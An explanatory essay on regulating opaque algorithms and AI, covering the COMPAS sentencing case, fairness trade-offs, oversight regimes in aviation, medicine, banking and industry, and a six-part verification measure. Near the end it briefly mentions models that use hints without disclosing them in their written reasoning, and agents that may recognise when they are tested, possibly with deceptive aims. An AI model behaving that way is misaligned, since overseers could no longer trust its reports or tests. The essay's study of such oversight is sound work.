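The stakes are higher when a court uses a score to help set a prison sentence. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee a traffic officer. A report from COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Rudin criticises, rated Loomis as high risk. The judge had the report and sentenced him to six years in prison.

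Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company that owned COMPAS kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. As safeguards, the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings with it, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minorities fairly.

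These safeguards gave Loomis a way to correct errors but not the grounds for his score. They may also be weaker than they look, because a judge needs to know something about a score to use it sensibly. If the score already counts a man's earlier convictions and the judge then lengthens his sentence for them, they count against him twice. A warning that the method is secret does not help the judge avoid this.

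The secrecy may have added very little accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether they would be arrested again within two years about 65% of the time. A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions, and was simple enough for a court to read aloud, was right about 67% of the time. The data came from one Florida county, so they do not show that the formula would have worked equally well in Wisconsin. But given this result, anyone who wants to keep a score secret should have to justify it.

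A readable formula would not have settled whether the score treated people equally. Among defendants whom the police did not arrest again, COMPAS had rated about 40% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants as high risk. The company replied that a high score meant about the same chance of arrest for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose the police later arrest 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another:

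| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested again | 60 | 40 |
| People rated high risk | 60 | 40 |
| Of those rated high risk, arrested again | 45 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Of those not arrested again, rated high risk | 15 of 40 (38%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

A high rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people in Group A who are not arrested are more than twice as likely to get one as those in the other group. When arrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot equalize both the reliability of a high rating and the chance that someone who is not arrested gets one. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters, even if they know how the model works.

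### Whether algorithms face a double standard

Human decisions are opaque too, as Lipton pointed out. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. A loan officer's reasons may be rationalisations that she sincerely believes, yet people accept an explanation based on what she knew and was trying to achieve. Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should usually be enough for algorithms.

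Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) note in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that a hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of her thinking. It relies on her training, exams and results, and on the possibility that she will lose her licence. They also argue that people can contest decisions without access to a model's internals, and cite counterfactual explanations and credit notices as evidence.

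An opaque model is in one respect easier to test than a person, because a bank can run it twice with only the applicant's sex changed but can't make a loan officer forget an applicant and judge her again as a man. Dressel and Farid's study also gives little reason to idealise human judgement. People recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would be arrested again, as COMPAS does. Their pooled answers were about as accurate as COMPAS. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the answers were wrong for 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants.

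*Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh 2022) argues that some situations do justify a higher standard for algorithms. One reason is scale. A prejudiced loan officer may affect a few hundred applicants a year, and they can try another bank, but many banks may use the same model. Another reason is that people know roughly how other people think. If an officer says that an applicant's income was too low, a colleague can guess how she would treat the next applicant, but a model may rely on a pattern that would never occur to anyone.

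Both replies support stricter testing of algorithms more clearly than a duty to explain their inner workings. The bank can run a model on thousands of applicants to see how it treats them, and it can disclose the model's inputs and offer an appeal even if no one understands the weights. The case for a readable model is strongest when the person needs the actual grounds for the decision and a readable model is about as accurate as the opaque one. Dressel and Farid found a simple model that was about as accurate as COMPAS.

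The comparison with surgeons also works less well for courts. A patient mainly wants the operation to succeed, but a defendant is entitled to hear why a judge is sending him to prison. In *Loomis*, the double standard favored the software, because the judge had to explain the sentence but the company did not have to explain how it calculated the risk score.

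## How regulators apply the conditions

The judges in *Loomis* ruled on opaque software after a court had already used it, whereas regulators try to set their terms in advance. In aviation, medicine, banking and industrial safety, they let other measures make up for a limited understanding of the model. Each field also has cases in which those measures are not enough:

| Field | What can make up for limited understanding | When it is not enough |
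|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EU) | A monitor with a conventional backup | The developer has not analysed the hazards, or the function is among the most critical |
| Software that advises doctors (US) | A doctor who can check the basis of the advice | The doctor has to rely mainly on the software |
| Banking (US) | Comparisons with real outcomes and other models, limits on use, close monitoring | The law entitles a customer to reasons |
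| Industrial safety (international) | Extra methods of checking the AI, or keeping it out of the safety function | The AI performs the safety function and nobody knows a sufficient way to check it |

### Aviation

The clearest rule comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its concept paper on machine learning guides companies seeking approval for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency expects two kinds of evidence about a model. Learning assurance shows that the developer managed the data and training well enough for the model to work on new inputs. Explainability means giving users, engineers and investigators understandable information about how the system reached its outputs.

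EASA anticipates that developers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for both. They can then add "safety risk mitigation", an extra layer of protection against the risk that remains. Suppose a company has trained a neural network to work out from camera images where an aircraft is in relation to the runway. The company would go through roughly these steps:

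1. Plan the work for all the other requirements, and see where the evidence on learning assurance and explainability will fall short.
2. Decide whether the shortfall calls for extra protection. This is more likely if the system has a larger share of the work or a more critical function. Relevant experience in service also counts.
3. Choose the protection. A monitor could compare the network's position with one from conventional instruments. If the two differ too much, it could disconnect the network and leave the instruments in charge. The company might also give pilots a switch to turn the function off.
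4. Include the protection in the safety assessment and, where necessary, show that it is independent enough of the network.

The monitor in step 3 is a Simplex design. EASA lets the company use it only to compensate for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, not for an incomplete safety assessment, weak information security or neglected ethical objectives.

This restriction fits the condition that people understand the bad outcomes in advance. In the safety assessment, the company works out what would happen if the network placed the aircraft 20 metres to the left of its true position. The company needs to know this before it can determine how large a disagreement the monitor should allow.

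Some uses remain closed to AI even with a good monitor. Engineers grade the parts of an aircraft system by how much harm a failure could do. For now, EASA will not accept AI components that include parts graded A or B, where A is the most critical grade. Engineers can sometimes justify a lower grade for a part by backing it up with an independent one, but EASA tells them not to lower any grades within AI components. It explains that it has little operating experience to go on, and that nobody has yet settled how a company could comply with some of the hardest objectives.

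It seems reasonable to gain experience on less critical parts first, because the monitor on the stalling A300 met its specification and still made things worse. A supporter of the Simplex architecture could object that a sound monitor and fallback make the quality of the model irrelevant, even in critical functions, and in principle that is right. Limiting models to less critical parts also excludes companies with exceptionally good monitors and fallbacks.

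The pilots' switch is a much weaker safeguard than the monitor. EASA expects people to accept wrong outputs uncritically more often as AI does more of the work, and a pilot who trusts the network has no reason to use the switch. Another EASA objective requires companies to ensure that a system carries no risk of over-reliance, which seems very hard to show for a system that pilots find useful.

The concept paper is guidance, and the agency has not yet finished the rules that will follow it. The Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first formal proposal to 10 November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 the agency also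 extended its concept paper to advanced automation, including operations where no human user is present. In those operations nobody could use the switch, so automatic safeguards would have to provide all the protection.

### Medicine

Konrad and colleagues describe the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA asks whether a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. This is one of several tests that decide whether the software counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates much more closely.

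A doctor can check the basis for a recommendation without understanding the computation that produced it. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic and shows her the patient's kidney test and the relevant line of a treatment guideline. She can check both, even if an opaque model found them. If the program shows only a risk score calculated from hundreds of entries in the patient's record, she cannot check the basis for it. In effect, the FDA lets the doctor's knowledge of medicine substitute for knowledge of the model.

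This works only if doctors check the program's advice. The test is whether a doctor can review the advice, but a busy doctor may approve it after a glance. A developer could pass the test with a well-designed screen even if doctors then follow the program nearly every time.

Software that fails the test can still reach patients, but it generally has to go through the FDA's medical device process. People then depend on outside evidence, which can go out of date, as the example of the closed factory showed. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 FDA-approved AI devices. Only 62 of them (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective post-market surveillance study, which is planned in advance to follow a device once it is in use.

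The makers of some of the other 630 devices may monitor them without mentioning it in the documents, but outsiders cannot rely on monitoring they don't know about. London's argument from aspirin and lithium is weaker for a device that nobody follows after approval, because doctors learned about those drugs over decades of treating patients with them.

### Banking

From 2011, US bank regulators had joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of banks' statistical models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

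The regulators recommend that a bank validate a model before using it. The bank should examine whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. The regulators don't insist on a theoretical understanding of every model, and say that for some, interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank with an opaque fraud detector could therefore run it beside a simple one and investigate the payments on which the two disagree. The regulators also advise banks to assess models together, because several may fail at once if they share data or assumptions.

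The Federal Reserve and its partners also allow compensating controls when an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank can limit the model's use or monitor its results more closely. During a wave of fraud, for example, it might let a new detector block only payments under $500 and have staff review a sample of them every day. These controls make up for a temporary lack of evidence, whereas the monitor in an aircraft may have to make up for a lack of understanding for as long as the aircraft is in service.

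Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI (such as chatbots) and AI agents, the models that people understand least, because the technology is new and changing quickly.

In November 2026 one of the partners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), published a framework for bank examiners that addressed those models. It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an October executive order, but the term includes ordinary AI. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure or misuse grow. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

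Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors examiners may consider, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much the system can do by itself, how sensitive its data is, and whether anyone can explain or trace its outputs. The suggested safeguards for agents are much like the refund shop's: minimal permissions, limits on the rate of actions, automatic cut-offs, kill switches and tested fallbacks. Examiners may also check that human reviewers have the time, information and authority to stop an action.

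Because explainability is only one factor among several, a bank can use an opaque model freely for low-stakes work, but not for lending. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers. The same article says the explainability factor covers whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for the notices it owes refused applicants. A kill switch can stop further refusals but doesn't provide those reasons.

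The OCC also warns about models that invent fees, rates or policies, and suggests that banks restrict what software may state automatically and verify important statements. The same advice would help the shop with its agent's unwanted promises. Legal 500 adds that after an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent confirm that it has put things right. If a chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee for a week, the bank can repay the customers it misled only if it was already keeping searchable records of the conversations.

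None of this creates new duties. Much of the OCC's text concerns what banks "may" or "could" do, and Greenberg Traurig notes that banks need not assess themselves against it. But examiners were already asking about these matters. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a central concern was whether AI could do or access more than intended. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* reported questions about how banks limit, audit and shut down their agents. A bank can answer all of these questions without knowing how the model works.

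Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until early 2025, makes this approach explicit in *AI Actionability Over Interpretability* (2025). He proposes that banks stop trying to interpret generative models and instead organise their use so that people can fix what goes wrong. He sees promise in three techniques: chain-of-thought reasoning, splitting a task into a chain of separate prompts, and recording each step an agent takes.

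For example, a bank might use one prompt to extract an applicant's income from her payslips, another to add up her debts and a third to draft a summary for the loan officer. If the summary gives the wrong income, an employee can find in the intermediate results that the model read a weekly wage as a monthly one, and add a check at that step. The employee doesn't need to know why the model misread the payslip to fix the process.

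Hsu's idea works well for errors that somebody notices and can undo. It protects less against plausible errors, such as a slightly understated income that leads to a refusal. Data extraction also deserves more confidence than written reasoning, because the employee can compare an extracted income with the payslip but has no similar way to check that a model's written reasoning matches its computation.

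### Industrial safety

In factories, engineers can often keep the AI away from the job of preventing accidents. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that two international standards bodies published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety. Functional safety concerns equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, such as a sensor that stops a robot arm when someone comes near. The report combines two classifications. One sorts AI technology by how well engineers can check it:

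- Class I: they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods that make up the difference.
- Class III: engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods.

The other classification sorts uses by the AI's role. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use AI only to develop that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, engineers have kept the AI from affecting the safety function by separating the two. A class III model is unsuitable for deciding when to stop the robot arm but may be acceptable for sorting photographs of finished parts.

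Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose a neural network plans the arm's movements, and a simple light sensor stops the arm whenever a person gets too close. The network has no part in stopping the arm, but it affects how often the sensor has to act. If the sensor fails once in every 10,000 times, and people get too close 10 times a day, the factory can expect a failure about every 1,000 days. If a new version of the network swings the arm closer to people and raises that to 100 times a day, the factory can expect a failure about every 100 days with the same sensor.

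### The EU AI Act and the open-box fallacy

The EU's AI Act applies across many fields and treats certain uses of AI in areas such as credit, employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as high-risk. Konrad and colleagues point out that the Act regulates these systems through duties such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. The Act also requires that the people who use a system can interpret its output, which is much less demanding than explaining its internal computation. The duties for these uses were postponed in July 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the same part of the Act, so aviation will get its own version of these duties.

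Konrad and colleagues want a common way to judge whether such arrangements are adequate. They accept that evidence from inside a model can help people decide whether to use it. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for the demand that this evidence settle the decision. A regulator could understand a model perfectly and still be wrong to approve it, for instance if nobody would notice when it stopped working well.

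They also argue that regulators should approve a particular use of a model, never the model in general, because AI can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks. But on one complex management problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it.

Their proposed measure, Verification Coverage, has six components:

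| Component | What there should be evidence of |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved task |
| Verifier strength | That someone or something can check the outputs, even as the model becomes more capable |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures and changes after release |
| Accountability clarity | A named person or organisation that is responsible |
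| Contestability | A way for affected people to get reasons and appeal, with records of how appeals turn out |
| Revocation readiness | Agreed triggers for restricting or withdrawing the system, and someone to act on them |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 if it is not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

VC<sub>min</sub> = min(*v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, …, *v*<sub>6</sub>)

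An employer with five of the six components would score 5/6, or 0.83, on a simple average, but 0 under this rule. Strong evidence of accuracy, for example, does not make up for the lack of an appeal. A regulator may consider approval if the result is 1, but it does not have to approve.

Konrad and colleagues then rate five existing regimes on the same components. A high rating means that law or routine practice provides the component, a medium one that it is partial or unevenly enforced, and a low one that it is thin or hard to use:

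| Regime | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and critical infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

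Konrad and colleagues describe the table as illustrative, and it should not be relied on heavily. New York City, for example, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only after a recent bias audit, with a public summary and notice to candidates. Konrad and colleagues say this gives a rejected applicant no meaningful appeal, yet they rate contestability in employment as medium, perhaps because that row also covers state laws. The high rating for monitoring in autonomous systems rests partly on a US order that requires companies to report certain crashes. Those reports would not necessarily include a case where a robotaxi blocked a fire engine without hitting anything.

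Every regime has at least one low rating, so if a low rating counts as 0, all five would fail the weakest-component rule. That includes medicine, which has the best-known examples of relying on things nobody fully understands. The standard could be too strict, or all five regimes could need improvement. However, the table rates what a regime generally provides, so a careful hospital could supply monitoring that its regulator does not ensure.

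### An X-ray model under the six requirements

Suppose a hospital wants an opaque model to flag chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads those first. She still reads every scan eventually. The hospital might assess its plan like this:

- Domain coverage: the hospital approves the model for adults scanned on its fixed machines. Of 10,000 recent scans, 9,400 qualify, and it sends the rest to the ordinary queue.
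- Verifier strength: the radiologist's own reading provides a check on every flag and every missing flag.
- Monitoring maturity: in trials, the model missed 10% of collapsed lungs. The hospital sees only about 20 cases a month, too few to show much, so it looks at the latest 120.
- Accountability clarity: the head of radiology is responsible.
- Contestability: a patient whose scan waited too long can ask why and have a doctor review the case.
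- Revocation readiness: nobody has decided what would make the hospital turn the model off.

The plan scores 0 because it has no trigger. The hospital can easily fix this by deciding that the head of radiology will turn the model off within a day if it has missed more than 20 of the latest 120 collapsed lungs. If the model still misses 10% of collapsed lungs, a given set of 120 cases has less than a 1% chance of exceeding that limit. If the miss rate has doubled to 20%, the chance is about 80%.

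The weakest-component rule helped here, because the hospital might have gone ahead without a trigger if it had looked at the average of 0.83. But a score of 1 is little evidence of how good a trigger is, since the hospital could have chosen 60 misses instead of 20 and documented that just as thoroughly. Domain coverage has a similar problem. Konrad and colleagues suggest measuring it as a share of real use but do not say what share is enough for a 1.

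The hospital may also have overlooked a harm. When the model moves some scans to the front of the queue, the others wait longer. If it raises many false alarms, a patient with severe pneumonia may wait hours longer than before. The hospital's monitoring would not show this delay because it counts only collapsed lungs.

None of the six components requires the hospital to search for such harms before it starts. A patient's complaint might expose the problem, which is why Konrad and colleagues value evidence from affected people. EASA's approach is better here because it requires a safety assessment that no other measure can replace. A hospital would do well to carry out a hazard analysis first and then apply the six components.

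### Whether a surgeon's licence is a good precedent

The six components come largely from the way societies license human experts such as surgeons. Konrad and colleagues stress that they are comparing institutions, not claiming that AI resembles a person. On that reading, the comparison shows that societies have long allowed high-stakes work without access to the mechanism behind each decision. But the checks that suffice for surgeons may not suffice for AI models, because they rely partly on what surgeons have in common with their examiners.

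An examiner can test a surgeon on a few dozen topics and draw conclusions about many others, since a person who can repair a complicated fracture can almost certainly recognise a simple one. That inference is much less safe with AI. Konrad and colleagues mention models that recognise letters but cannot reliably count them. They respond by approving narrower uses, which helps, but somebody still has to find out where the model fails within the approved use. The X-ray model might do well on most adults but badly on those with scoliosis, and nobody would know unless the trials had included enough of them.

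Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that medical exams can also test a candidate's understanding of disease and treatment, so a surgeon's licence rests partly on trust in her reasoning. An examiner can put the same questions to a model, but its answers are weaker evidence of how it reasons. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which models often used hints from researchers without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

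Licensing also relies on surgeons' motives. A surgeon who hides her mistakes risks her career, and most surgeons want their patients to recover. A model has no career to lose, so withdrawing its approval stops further harm, but the threat of withdrawal doesn't deter the model. The threat can still influence the hospital and the developer, but only if they would be harmed by the model's failure.

An AI model can change overnight when its supplier updates it, which does not happen to a surgeon. A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, while a fault in a model can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day. Withdrawing a faulty model can be just as quick, which is an advantage over tracking down thousands of poorly trained doctors, provided that the hospitals have kept another way to do the work.

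These differences only slightly weaken the case for the X-ray model, because a radiologist reads every scan and the worst effect of a missed flag is a delay. They matter far more for an agent that can act by itself and may recognise when it is being tested. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that it is necessary wherever nothing else gives a reliable signal. They add that detecting a problem is not the same as correcting it, and cite the 53-point gap as evidence. But a regulator assessing a capable agent first has to know whether the agent is one of the exceptional cases where looking inside is necessary, and none of the six components is designed to establish that.
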